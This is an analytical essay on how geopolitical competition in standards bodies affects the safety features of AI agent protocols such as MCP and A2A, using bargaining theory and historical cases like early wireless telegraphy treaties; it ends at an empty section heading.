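# How geopolitical rivalry in standards bodies shapes the safety features of AI agent protocols

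## Agent protocols, standards bodies and safety features

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes agent systems as ones that perceive their environment, make decisions and act towards specific goals without constant human intervention. To act, an agent has to deal with other people's software, such as an airline's database, a bank's payment service or another company's agent. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for those exchanges. It sets the format of requests and answers, and sometimes how each side proves its identity.

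Governments have begun to care who writes the standards for AI agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and one of its three pillars covers both industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and a Chinese state research institute have also started work on agent standards. Because agent protocols include the mechanisms people can use to identify, limit and stop an agent, competition over the standards is partly about these safety features.

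### One trip, two protocols

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for agents to reach tools and data. Without it, developers might have to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and tool. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares agent protocols with those of the internet, cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about fifteen months after its release. The internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of hosts.

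The Model Context Protocol documentation uses holiday planning to show how the protocol works. A user in New York asks an assistant to plan a week in Barcelona for two on a budget of $3,000. The assistant runs inside an application called the host. For each outside program it uses, called a server, the host creates a connector called a client. In this example there is one client for travel, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. Each client requests a list of tools from its server. Each tool on the list has a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of its inputs. The travel server's flight search, for example, needs two cities and a date. The language model reads the list, selects a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call to the server, which returns the flights as data that the model can read.

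Booking calls for more care than searching. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2025), a form shows the user the $3,000 price for flights and hotel. The only required field is the confirmation; the seat preference and $150 travel insurance are optional. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current rules for tool calls, a server that needs such an answer replies with a request for input instead of a result, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Real services can be more restrictive than the documentation's examples. Booking.com runs an MCP server for approved partners, but according to *About Booking.com MCP server*, its documented tools cover only search and discovery, so an agent can't use them to book a room.

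Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers a different case, in which the assistant hands part of the job to somebody else's agent. A2A Project's *What is A2A?* also uses the example of a trip, which it splits among agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the steps of the exchange. The assistant first fetches the hotel agent's card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The assistant then sends a message describing the work and usually gets back a task with an ID. The task's state changes from submitted to working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Two other states mean that the agent has paused to wait for either information or authorization. The task's output, such as a reservation, comes back as an "artifact".

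A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The user's assistant receives that agent's card, a task ID and the task's states, but not its model, memory, plan or tools. This makes oversight harder than under MCP, where the host controls consent and permissions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), and can show the user each call because every call passes through it. After an assistant delegates a booking over A2A, the hotel agent may call twenty tools or pass the work to a third agent while the user's own software receives only the status "working". A safeguard that covers those later steps has to be built into the protocol or agreed separately between the companies.

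### Four routes to a standard

Protocols and standards are not clearly distinct, because many specifications become de facto standards through use, without any official decision. Bucknall and colleagues borrow a taxonomy with three classes: standards that a single company promotes, consortia (industry-led organisations without government authority) and formal standards organisations. They count the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols, as a consortium. But its entry rules differ so much from those of a consortium that charges membership fees that it makes more sense to treat it as a fourth class.

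| Route | Example | Who may take part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | Anthropic, with MCP until December 2025 | Whomever the company lets in | The company |
| Consortium | Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) | Fee-paying members; outsiders can contribute to projects | Boards of member companies, and each project's maintainers |
| Open engineering body | IETF | Any individual | Working-group chairs, who judge "rough consensus", then a steering group |
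| Formal or treaty body | ISO/IEC; ITU | National standards bodies at ISO/IEC; governments at the ITU, with companies in the technical work | The national bodies; the member governments |

MCP and A2A have both moved from the first row to the second. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the AAIF, a fund under the Linux Foundation in which eight companies hold nearly all the board seats. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it joined MCP in the AAIF in August 2026. The two protocols most likely to carry the Barcelona booking therefore belong to one organisation, which has no seats for governments. A state that wants to change them has to influence companies through persuasion, procurement or law.

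The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group, and participants settle questions by rough consensus, which they often gauge by humming. A committee of ten contributors, chosen by lot from those who attend regularly, appoints much of the leadership. In practice, this openness has limits. Companies pay engineers to take part full-time "as individuals", and Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts from 2010 to 2019. The IETF has no national delegations, but a government can still encourage its firms to send more engineers.

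The IETF's work on agents is still at an early stage. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a participant's personal view, describes a side meeting in Montreal with 125 people in the room and about as many online, and a plan to propose a working group. The post argues that standards from an open body usually reach further than a single vendor's. MCP fits that claim poorly, since one company wrote it and a direct competitor adopted it within five months.

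States act most directly in formal standards bodies. ISO and its sister organisation IEC work through national standards bodies, one for each country, while the ITU is a treaty organisation whose members are governments. Approval by these bodies carries weight in regulation and public purchasing, but it does not guarantee that anyone uses the standard. In the 1980s ISO and the CCITT, the ITU committee that later became its standardisation sector, developed Open Systems Interconnection, a complete rival to the internet's protocols, with the backing of the European Community, IBM and others. By the early 1990s many of the committees working on it were coordinating by email over the internet protocols they meant to replace.

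A sponsor can also choose among the four routes and take a proposal to whichever body is most likely to approve it, which is called forum shopping. A government whose firms hold no seats in the consortium has strong reason to go to the ITU, while a company with a popular product has little.

### Five safety features

Here, a safety feature is a part of a protocol that lets someone identify, limit, approve, record or stop what an agent does. This definition excludes much of AI safety, such as how developers train the model. It covers five features, and all five are useful for the trip to Barcelona.

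**Identity.** Before the assistant sends a traveller's name and dates to the hotel agent, it needs to verify who runs that agent, because an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. A2A's defence is a digital signature on the card. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the signature lets the client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare notes that the signature shows that nobody has tampered with the card, but that whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the booking is a separate decision.

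The hotel side also needs to know who is sending a request. Booking.com requires an affiliate ID and a secret key with every request, but these identify the partner company, not the traveller or the particular agent. Knowing a program's identity also doesn't guarantee how it will behave later. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that built up trust over fifteen versions and then began copying users' emails to an outside server.

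**Limits on authority.** The hotel agent should be able to reserve a room below an agreed price but not read the traveller's email. MCP lets a server tailor its tool list to the caller's permissions, so an agent without the right to book never sees the booking tool. Limiting authority is difficult because so many parties are involved. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical deployment includes more than a user and an application, and that its trust relationships may cross organisational boundaries. A2A adds rules for long chains of agents. A credential that an agent obtains during one pause must not be assumed to cover later messages on the same task, so a traveller who consents to a deposit has not also agreed to an upgrade an hour later. Credentials should also be sent outside the chain, because otherwise every agent along the way could read them.

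**Human approval.** The form with the $3,000 on it is a simple example of a request for human approval. Over A2A, the hotel agent marks its task as waiting for authorization and explains why. The assistant can answer, negotiate or refuse, and if it is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. More prompts do not always give people more control, though. The IETF post, which uses a restaurant booking in Shenzhen as its example, calls for a person to confirm any payment, but it also raises the question of whether standardisation would cause prompt fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they approve them all. The MCP documentation suggests settings that approve certain safe operations in advance. Whether these settings weaken or improve human control depends on which operations the application's maker considers safe.

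**Logging and traceability.** If the couple arrive in Barcelona and the hotel has no record of them, somebody has to reconstruct which agent did what, and on whose instruction. The MCP documentation proposes logging every tool call and its result. A2A gives each task an ID and groups related tasks under a shared context, so records from different companies can be joined. Ghumare reports that builders still complain about traceability because one request can cross from A2A into an agent that calls MCP servers through another layer, and each layer keeps its own records.

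**Revocation or interruption.** Interrupting an agent stops a task that is under way, while revoking a permission or credential prevents the agent from starting anything new with it. A traveller who changes plans while the hotel agent is still comparing rooms can stop the task with A2A's cancel command. If the task has already finished, the command returns an error and the reservation stands. Any refund then depends on the hotel's cancellation policy, which no agent protocol controls.

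### Oversight for the user, access for the state

It also matters who can use each of the five features. User oversight means control or visibility for the person or organisation an agent acts for, while state access means control or visibility for a government, through registration, interception or compulsory records. The same mechanism can often provide either.

A single register of agents can provide both identity and revocation. A2A currently has no standard register; agents find one another at a known web address or through catalogues that somebody has to compile. If a travel-industry association set one up, its entry for the hotel agent could hold an identifier, the name of the responsible company, a public key and a status, active or suspended. The traveller's assistant would look up the entry, find a real company behind the agent and go ahead. If the agent started taking deposits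 for rooms that do not exist, the association would suspend the entry, and every assistant that checks the register would stop dealing with it.

If a ministry runs the register and makes registration compulsory for every agent, including the traveller's own assistant, the government can find the operator of any agent. It can also suspend an agent for political reasons as easily as for fraud. Neither power requires any change to the fields in the entry. If assistants have to query the register before each transaction, the queries also create a record of who dealt with whom, and when.

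The difference lies in who runs the register, whether registration is compulsory, who may search the register, on what grounds the operator can suspend an entry, and what right of appeal exists. A protocol that only requires each agent to present a registered identifier settles none of these questions. A standard full of identity and logging requirements may therefore do very little for users, and counting such requirements is a poor way to tell whose interests it serves. State access can also make users safer, as when a consumer-protection agency uses it to trace the fraudulent hotel agent.

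### Feature status

Specifications use capitalised verbs to mark how binding a rule is. MUST makes a feature required, SHOULD makes it recommended and MAY makes it optional. Anything the specification leaves unregulated is out of scope. In MCP, a server that offers tools MUST declare that it does. The rule that there is always a human able to deny tool calls is only a SHOULD, so a travel application can book a hotel without asking anyone and still conform to the protocol.

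A feature's status depends both on how the standard words it and on whether developers implement it, whether products switch it on by default, and whether anybody checks. HTTPS, the standard for web encryption, existed in 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual change to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate for federal sites, none of which altered the text of the standard.

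A contest over a protocol can leave a feature in one of six conditions. It may be kept as it was, weakened, made optional, put out of scope, split by bloc, or newly added. Agent protocols are young, but several of these have already happened in some form:

- Authorization entered MCP in March 2025 as an optional addition. Signatures on agent cards arrived in version 0.3 of A2A, and version 1.0 then specified exactly how to produce and check them.
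- The Agentic AI Foundation lists MCP's built-in log messages as proposed for deprecation, with at least twelve months before removal. Developers would use separate logging tools instead, so the feature would leave the protocol without necessarily leaving the products.
- In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits pass a start-up command to the operating system without checking it. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes a trustworthy configuration and that safeguards are the job of whoever builds the host application. That puts the protection out of scope. One proposed fix would have broken the way every existing server of that type starts, a good example of how an installed base, the systems already using a specification, makes later changes costly.

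Protocols might instead split by bloc, with each group of countries and firms sharing one set of protocols and rules. A hotel agent in Barcelona might then follow different rules from one in Shanghai, and a gateway would translate between them. The gateway could transmit the dates and price correctly but lose the request for human approval if the other protocol has no way to express it.

The desire to simplify code and avoid breaking thousands of servers would explain every change in the list without geopolitics. Any claim that rivalry between states weakens safety features must therefore compare the status of each of the five features under competition among governments and their firms with the status that commercial and engineering pressures would have produced anyway. A separate question is whether the resulting feature gives control to users, governments, or both. Rivalry might give a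 feature a firmer status and also give a government control over it, for example by making a voluntary identity check a universal requirement and putting a ministry in charge of the register.

Bucknall and colleagues explicitly exclude geopolitics from their analysis, though they acknowledge that standard-setting can be a way to advance geopolitical power. They argue from the internet's history that security becomes harder to add as a protocol spreads, but do not claim to have measured a deficit in MCP. They also conclude that a small number of people and companies currently decide what MCP contains. If both conclusions are right, a government that wants to add a safety feature, or use one for its own ends, will find this easiest now and will have to persuade only a handful of companies.

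## What bargaining theory predicts for safety features in contested standards

How hard a government will fight for a safety feature depends on what else it wants from the standard. Most governments also want their own firms' design to win, because those firms may then collect patent royalties, reach the market first and avoid redesigning their products. Economists and political scientists have modelled these contests since the 1980s. Their models contain no safety features, but adding one takes only a little arithmetic and lets us predict when rivalry would keep the feature out of a standard.

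### Agreement on having a standard, conflict over whose

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that scholars of international cooperation had paid too much attention to information and the design of institutions and too little to power. In communications, states mostly choose among outcomes on the Pareto frontier, where no state can gain unless another loses. They agree on what they want to avoid but disagree on which solution to adopt, and their relative bargaining power decides which one they choose. No common rules emerged for radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and states disagreed on principles, so the stronger states acted unilaterally. States did agree on rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where power was more even, and they changed those rules when new technologies shifted the balance of power.

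If Krasner is right, a safety feature needs more than merit to get into a standard. A state with bargaining power has to want the feature more than the other things it could use that power to get.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, model the problem as a simple game. Two players each choose between two designs. Both do better if they choose the same one, but each gets an extra private benefit if the common design is its own. When that benefit is small, a meeting is enough for them to agree. As it grows, each side pushes harder for its own design. The game has two stable outcomes, one for each design, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. Henry Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used games like this to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules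 than most economists think. The side that loses less from a failure to agree can hold out longer.

### A worked example

Suppose two blocs, A and B, each get a payoff of 6 from a common standard of their own design, 4 from a common standard of the rival's design, and 2 from separate standards. A safety feature adds *p* to A's payoff, even if only A uses it, and subtracts 1 from B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

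| Outcome | A's payoff if *p* = 1 | A's payoff if *p* = 3 | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's design, with the feature | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| A's design, without it | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B's design, with the feature | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| B's design, without it | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Separate standards, A uses the feature alone | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Separate standards, nobody uses it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose B will concede either the design or the feature, but not both. If *p* is 1, A gets 6 by keeping its design and 5 by keeping the feature, so it drops the feature. If *p* is 3, A gets 7 by keeping the feature and 6 by keeping its design, so it gives up the design. A's choice switches at *p* = 2, the difference between the 6 it gets under its own design and the 4 it gets under B's, without the feature in either case. B always prefers to concede the feature, since that leaves it with 5 instead of 4. The two blocs therefore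 want the same trade at *p* = 3, but at *p* = 1 they both fight for the design because the feature matters less to each of them.

B loses 1 if the feature is kept, so the two blocs together gain from it only when *p* is above 1. When *p* is between 1 and 2, A will still trade the feature away, even though it is worth more to A than B loses from it. If A could compensate B, for example by waiving a licence fee, they could keep the feature and both be better off. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can make such payments to each other.

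A can also get both its design and the feature. B gets 3 from A's design with the feature and only 2 on its own, so B will join if A commits first and refuses to compromise. The feature then survives even at *p* = 1. But suppose B's home market is so large that it would get 3.5 from a separate standard. B now refuses A's design with the feature but still accepts the design without it, which gives B 4. At *p* = 1, A drops the feature because B has a better alternative, even though the feature affects each side's payoff exactly as before. This is the clearest way that a rival's greater strength alone can weaken a safety feature.

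A bloc that cares a lot about the feature can split off and use it alone. At *p* = 3, A gets 5 by doing this, compared with 4 from B's design without the feature. The feature then survives, but only for A's users.

### Outsiders and distrust

Safety features also protect some people whose interests neither bloc considers. For example, a revocation mechanism might stop hijacked agents from sending fake reservations to hotels, including hotels that have never heard of the protocol. If the mechanism is worth 1 to A, −1 to B and 5 to outsiders, A still trades it for the design, and the world loses 5 overall. A would keep the feature only if it counted more than a fifth of the outsiders' benefit as its own.

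This suggests that some of the five safety features are more likely to be bargained away than others. A traveller who wants to approve a payment can choose an app that asks for approval, so A's firms have a commercial reason to care about human approval. Traceability and revocation protect many people who are not the firms' customers, so negotiators are likely to give them up earlier. Liability law or public purchasing rules could change that by making harm to outsiders costly for the firms.

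Distrust between the blocs can lead one of them to support a safety feature it would otherwise oppose. Suppose B suspects that A's design hides a channel for A's government, and expects to lose 1.5 from it. Without the feature, A's design is then worth only 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 to B. Now suppose the feature is a complete log of what each agent sends out, which B keeps on its own servers and can inspect. If the log removes the suspicion, the design with the feature is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to B, so B wants the feature.

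The effect depends on B being able to check for itself. If A's ministry holds the log, the feature reduces B's payoff further, and once the reduction exceeds 2, B prefers separate standards. So whether a feature gives users oversight or gives a state access can determine whether it gets into a common standard, as well as whom it serves. The arithmetic also holds only if blocs can separate the feature from the design. They couldn't do this with WAPI, China's rival security standard for Wi-Fi, because the security feature was the design in dispute.

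### Committees, races and friendly forums

The result depends on the procedure as well as the payoffs. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared a committee, whose members negotiate before anyone commits, with a market, where each side can commit irrevocably and hope that the other follows. In the committee, the two sides hold out until one gives in. The market resembles a game in which two people can grab a dollar. Whoever grabs it alone wins, but if both grab at once, both lose.

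Suppose the blocs enter such a race with the payoffs from the example, without the safety feature. In each round, both decide whether to commit to their own design or wait, and waiting does not reduce the payoffs. Let each commit with probability *q*. Committing yields 6 if the other waits and 2 if they collide, or 6 − 4*q* on average. Waiting yields 4 if the other commits and leads to another round if it doesn't, for an average of 4*q* + (1 − *q*)(6 − 4*q*). These averages are equal when *q* is one half. A quarter of rounds then end in a collision, half produce a leader and a follower, and a quarter lead to another round. One race in three therefore ends in separate standards, whereas a committee of equally patient members would eventually agree.

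Farrell and Saloner found that a committee is slower than a race but more likely to get the parties to coordinate, and that it does better overall even when speed matters. A hybrid, in which the parties keep talking but either can move first, does better still. In a committee, supporters of a safety feature can argue for it, but opponents can block it. In a race, the standard contains whatever the leader happened to ship. MCP began that way, with no authorization rules.

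Committees can resolve a deadlock in several ways. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) showed that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both endless bargaining and a coin toss, even if it knows nothing about the quality of the proposals. Their later survey describes another solution, an incomplete standard that covers what the parties can agree on and leaves the rest to "vendor specific options". A contested safety feature may well become one of these options, specified with MAY instead of MUST.

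Making a safety feature optional does the most damage when the feature needs cooperation at both ends. If A's firms can use a feature by themselves, making it optional gives A the full 6 + *p* and B its 4, which leaves little to dispute. Human approval comes close to this case, because the traveller's own assistant can ask before it pays, whatever the hotel's software does. Identity needs both sides, because a signature on an agent's card protects the traveller only if the hotel's side signs. Records also need cooperation, since a record that crosses five companies is only as complete as the least careful of them makes it.

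Sponsors can also avoid a difficult committee. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describe a sponsor who chooses among certifiers, some more sympathetic to sponsors and others more concerned with quality for users. The certifier examines the proposal, may demand changes, and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades more users.

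In a simplified version of Lerner and Tirole's model, users adopt a protocol once its appeal, its concessions to them and the weight of its endorsement add up to 10. A friendly forum's endorsement counts for 1 and a strict one's for 3. The sponsor of a protocol with an appeal of 9 can go to the friendly forum and concede nothing. If the appeal is 6, the sponsor must make either 3 points of concessions at the friendly forum or 1 point at the strict one, where the protocol might also be refused. In Lerner and Tirole's general result, too, sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

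If safety features are concessions to users, popular protocols can win adoption with the fewest of them. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that organisations that leaned towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions, as the theory predicts. The rules they examined include patent licensing and disclosure, however, so applying the result to safety is an extrapolation. A sponsor that is a state or a state-backed firm may also mainly need to persuade other governments. The concessions that win adoption could then be registers and interception points, which are useful to governments but of doubtful value to users.

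### Four kinds of global standard

Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) explains the outcome by the preferences of the great powers, meaning those with the largest domestic markets. Market size gives a government leverage because multinational companies adapt to their biggest customers and then prefer the same rules everywhere. In 2007 only the United States and the European Union had markets large enough to qualify. The Internet Governance Project's review, *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007), summarises the conditions for each of the book's four outcomes. The table adds what each outcome would mean for a safety feature.

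| Type | Great powers | Other countries | Likely result for a safety feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised | Agree | No strong opposition | Applies widely, if the great powers want it |
| Club | Agree | Opposed | Applies among members, who press others to join |
| Rival | Disagree | Cluster around each power | Differs by bloc, and may be lost at a gateway |
| Sham | Disagree | Widely divided | Appears in the text, with no enforcement |

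Drezner's examples include international finance for club standards and genetically modified organisms for rival standards. According to the review, the sham category includes Article 19, the international guarantee of free expression. Sham standards can mislead anyone who judges safety features by reading specifications.

Drezner also drops the assumption that a common standard is always better than none. Adapting can cost so much that governments sensibly keep separate standards, as they have with electrical sockets. If separate standards gave each bloc a payoff of 4.5 in the worked example, neither would accept the rival's design for a payoff of 4, and only a side payment could get them to adopt a common standard.

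China's market now makes it one of the great powers, so harmonisation needs one more government to agree. That makes rival and sham standards more likely in general, but perhaps not for every feature. The US, the EU and China all have reasons to want a bank to know which company's agent is requesting money, but they have much less reason to agree on who may read the agent's logs.

### Conflict and delay at the IETF

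Most of this theory has had little quantitative testing. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, is a valuable exception, and the estimates here are from the fuller manuscript, Simcoe (2010). In Simcoe's model, each member of a committee sponsors a proposal, and the proposals improve over time. In every round the member with the best one offers it to the others, along with concessions, and it passes only if all of them accept. A member whose own proposal has lost accepts when

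π(*x*, 0) + γ*b* ≥ β*V*

π(*x*, 0) is the loser's payoff from a standard of quality *x*, *b* is the concession, and β*V* is the discounted value of continuing to bargain. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of what the conceding side gives up that the recipient gains. Some delay is useful because proposals improve. The committee takes too long only if winning brings a private benefit and concessions are inefficient, meaning γ is below 1. The same difficulty can cause A and B to lose a worthwhile feature when *p* is between 1 and 2.

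To test the model, Simcoe used drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, when the internet became a business. Simcoe measured commercial conflict by a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of organisations on a group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses. Simply comparing groups could mislead, because commercially important technology might also be more complicated. But the IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process without receiving the IETF's endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe therefore measured how much more a high ratio slowed standards than it slowed these other documents.

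Across 1,166 published documents, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an added delay of roughly eight months, compared with an average of about sixteen months for standards first submitted as drafts in 1993. Comparing documents within the same working group lowers the estimate to 5.4 days, while correcting for drafts that switch between tracks raises it to 12.3. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer in the main estimate, though the difference is not statistically significant within working groups. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade because they can't offer patent licences or support on another committee. Safety proposals from universities and civil society groups may face the same problem.

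The results for security work are inconclusive. Simcoe estimated the effect separately for each of the IETF's six technical areas, and it was not statistically significant in security. The two security estimates, −0.8 and 6.5 days per point, are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as in the applications area, where the estimates were 7.5 to 9 days. Agent protocols run at the application level, so if they behave like earlier internet standards, commercial conflict should slow their standardization.

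An eight-month delay would be long for a protocol that spreads as fast as MCP did, and developers who need a product now will not wait for a committee to finish a security extension. But slower work can produce better standards. Simcoe found that later documents more often cite standards that took longer to finish, although important standards might attract both more argument and more citations. The study measured conflict among firms, and it is hard to say whether government involvement would lengthen the delay. Governments may have larger stakes, but they can also trade concessions across more issues than a company can.

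### What the models leave out

Krasner and Drezner treat states as the main actors, but companies control MCP and A2A. A US company that sells in both blocs may care more about having one protocol than about which government's preferences it reflects. It may also have commercial reasons to keep a feature out. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms like to standardise whatever complements their products and to leave room for competition where they have a technical edge. A company that sells monitoring for agents would gain little from a protocol that included good monitoring for free. If the protocol then lacked good monitoring, an outsider could easily mistake geopolitics for the cause.

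The worked example also assumes that nothing has been deployed yet. Once thousands of servers run without a feature, adding it might lower B's payoff by 3 instead of 1. A's design with the feature is then worth 1 to B, less than the 2 it gets alone, so A can no longer win B's agreement by threatening to isolate it. Gateways also weaken this threat because they make separate standards more attractive to B. If a gateway raises B's payoff from separate standards to 3.5, A loses its leverage, just as it would against a rival with a large home market. Better gateways therefore make it harder to insist on a feature everywhere.

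Finally, the models do not cover what happens after adoption. The value *p* holds only if the feature works and people use it. If only half of A's products switched on a feature with a *p* of 3, and its value fell in proportion, it would be worth 1.5, less than the design worth 2 that A gave up to get it. Features can also turn out to be weaker than their users believed, as happened with the encryption in GSM mobile phones.

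## Case histories of rival national systems: radio, Wi-Fi, ciphers and internet design

In the bargaining models, rival states can trade a safety feature away, leave it optional, or insist on it because they distrust each other. Real contests are harder to interpret because the safety feature is often also someone's product or a way to hurt a competitor. Four contests between 1903 and 2021 are documented well enough to trace a safety feature from the first proposal to the final text.

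| Contest | Main parties | Forum | Protection at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless telegraphy | Germany and the US against Britain, Italy and the Marconi company | Treaty conferences in Berlin and London | A duty to answer ships that use other equipment | Distress calls covered from 1908, all ship-to-ship messages from 1913 |
| Wi-Fi security | China against the US and its chip makers | Trade talks, then ISO | Encryption and authentication | ISO chose the IEEE's design; China's survived at home |
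| National ciphers | The US National Security Agency (NSA), experts from allied countries, China | ISO/IEC, NIST, the IETF | Encryption free of hidden weaknesses | One US design withdrawn, two refused, China's available as options |
| "New IP" | Huawei and the Chinese government against Western governments and internet engineers | ITU | Traceable senders and a way to stop attacks | No standard |

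### Wireless at sea

In the early 1900s the Marconi company supplied the wireless sets, and often the operators, for most British ships that had wireless. It told its operators not to exchange ordinary messages with anyone using another maker's equipment. A Marconi shore station reportedly refused a message from Prince Heinrich of Prussia because his ship's set came from a competitor. His brother, Kaiser Wilhelm II, then called the first of two conferences in Berlin.

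Germany had commercial reasons to act as well. With the Kaiser's encouragement, two German firms founded a rival company, Telefunken, in 1903. Government contracts supplied 70 to 80 percent of its revenue in the early years, according to *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016). A duty to accept messages from any system would make ships safer and break Marconi's hold on the market.

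The 1903 conference produced only proposals (*Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*, reprinted in Howeth, 1963). Seven countries agreed that coast stations should accept telegrams from ships whatever equipment the ships carried. Stations were also to give priority to calls for help "unless practically impossible". Britain entered a general reservation. Italy objected that it had promised Marconi to keep the details of its installations secret.

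Twenty-seven countries came to the second conference, in October 1906, and made the distress rule much stricter. The treaty, printed in full in the U.S. Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), required stations to give distress calls absolute priority and answer them. A ship in trouble was to send three dots, three dashes and three dots. Every station that heard the signal had to stop its other traffic, and if the call named no particular station, all of them had to reply. The rule also applied to naval stations, which governments had exempted from nearly every other rule in the treaty.

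The dispute was over ordinary messages. Marconi's defenders argued that different systems could not work together reliably. The American delegates answered that the US Navy had used eight systems side by side for three years and was satisfied with the results (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The conference required ships and coast stations to exchange messages regardless of the system they used, but let a government exempt some coast stations if it opened others nearby that served everyone. Eighteen countries declared they would not use this exemption.

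At first, only the United States supported requiring ships to exchange messages with each other. The chief British delegate said that Britain would fight the proposal "tooth and nail". As other countries began to support it, Britain offered a compromise that limited the requirement to messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused any limit and won the vote almost unanimously. But Britain could not sign such a rule without breaking its contracts with Marconi, so the conference moved it into a separate agreement. Twenty-one countries signed that agreement, but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not.

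Tower called this a victory, but it may have made shipping somewhat less safe. A few months earlier, a member of the British parliament had asked about a report that the steamer *Vaderland* had refused to give information about a drifting wreck to an American vessel sent to destroy it. Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates, records that the Postmaster-General knew nothing of the incident but said such a refusal would ordinarily fit Marconi's practice. A warning about a wreck isn't a distress call, so the rule everyone accepted did not clearly cover it. The compromise the Americans turned down probably would have covered it, and would have bound the country with the most Marconi ships.

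Marconi's supporters in parliament made a reasonable case against ratification. They denied that the company ignored distress signals, and said that it instructed operators to accept them. They also argued that the treaty's two standard wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres, would make ships interfere with one another and freeze the technology at an inferior stage. The government replied that Marconi had already agreed to accept such a treaty (Hansard, 1907). The company had needed a Post Office licence in 1904, and officials had written the condition into the contract. Britain deposited its ratification on 30 June 1908, the day before the treaty took effect (UK Treaty Series, *International Radiotelegraphic Convention*, 1909).

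The treaty also gave states new powers. Each ship's station needed a government licence, and each operator needed a government certificate. Governments shared details of their stations so that they could be published. If a ship repeatedly broke the rules and its own government did nothing, another country could order its coast stations to refuse the ship's messages. In agent-protocol terms, this was a government-run register with revocation.

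The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, two months before the next conference opened in London. Governments had already agreed in 1906 to hold that conference, but the disaster drew attention to Marconi's rule. The Dominion's *Wireless Telegraphy* (1912), a newspaper report from the conference, describes evidence that Marconi operators still had instructions not to communicate with other systems. One steamer offered stores to the *Carpathia*, which had picked up the survivors, and received the reply "Wait" and, some hours later, "Shut up".

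But the rule does not explain the number of deaths. The *Titanic* and the *Carpathia* both carried Marconi operators, according to the U.S. Senate's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi, cont*. A requirement to listen around the clock might have helped more. Kovarik argues that it would have stopped the *Californian* from steaming away that night.

At the London conference, Britain, Italy and Japan accepted the duty to exchange messages between ships. The *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), published in the UK Treaty Series, moved this duty into the main treaty and extended the distress rule to calls "whencesoever they may come". Public anger over the *Titanic* and Marconi's commercial ties with Germany both favoured the change, and the surviving documents don't show which mattered more. Marconi testified in April 1912 that the company already held a share of the German wireless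 business, so it had much less to gain from refusing German messages. In 1928 the company's own journal, *Marconi Review*, described the Berlin decision as the birth of wireless as a universal means of communication.

Rivalry delayed the wider duty by about five years, from 1908, when it took effect for the countries that had signed the separate agreement, to 1913. It did not weaken the distress rule. It probably helped create the duty to interconnect, which had a powerful sponsor in Germany because it would help Germany's own firm and hurt the market leader.

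Compatible equipment did not make the governments trust each other. Tworek describes how German officials believed Marconi was building a worldwide network for Britain, although General von Moltke, who pressed the point, had no specific evidence. The British government had in fact fallen out with Marconi over such a plan. Germany still spent heavily on its own wireless stations to avoid cables it thought Britain controlled. During the First World War it trusted wireless too much, and British codebreakers read its naval messages. A state that leaves a rival's network for security may end up with a less secure one.

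### WAPI and the Wi-Fi standard

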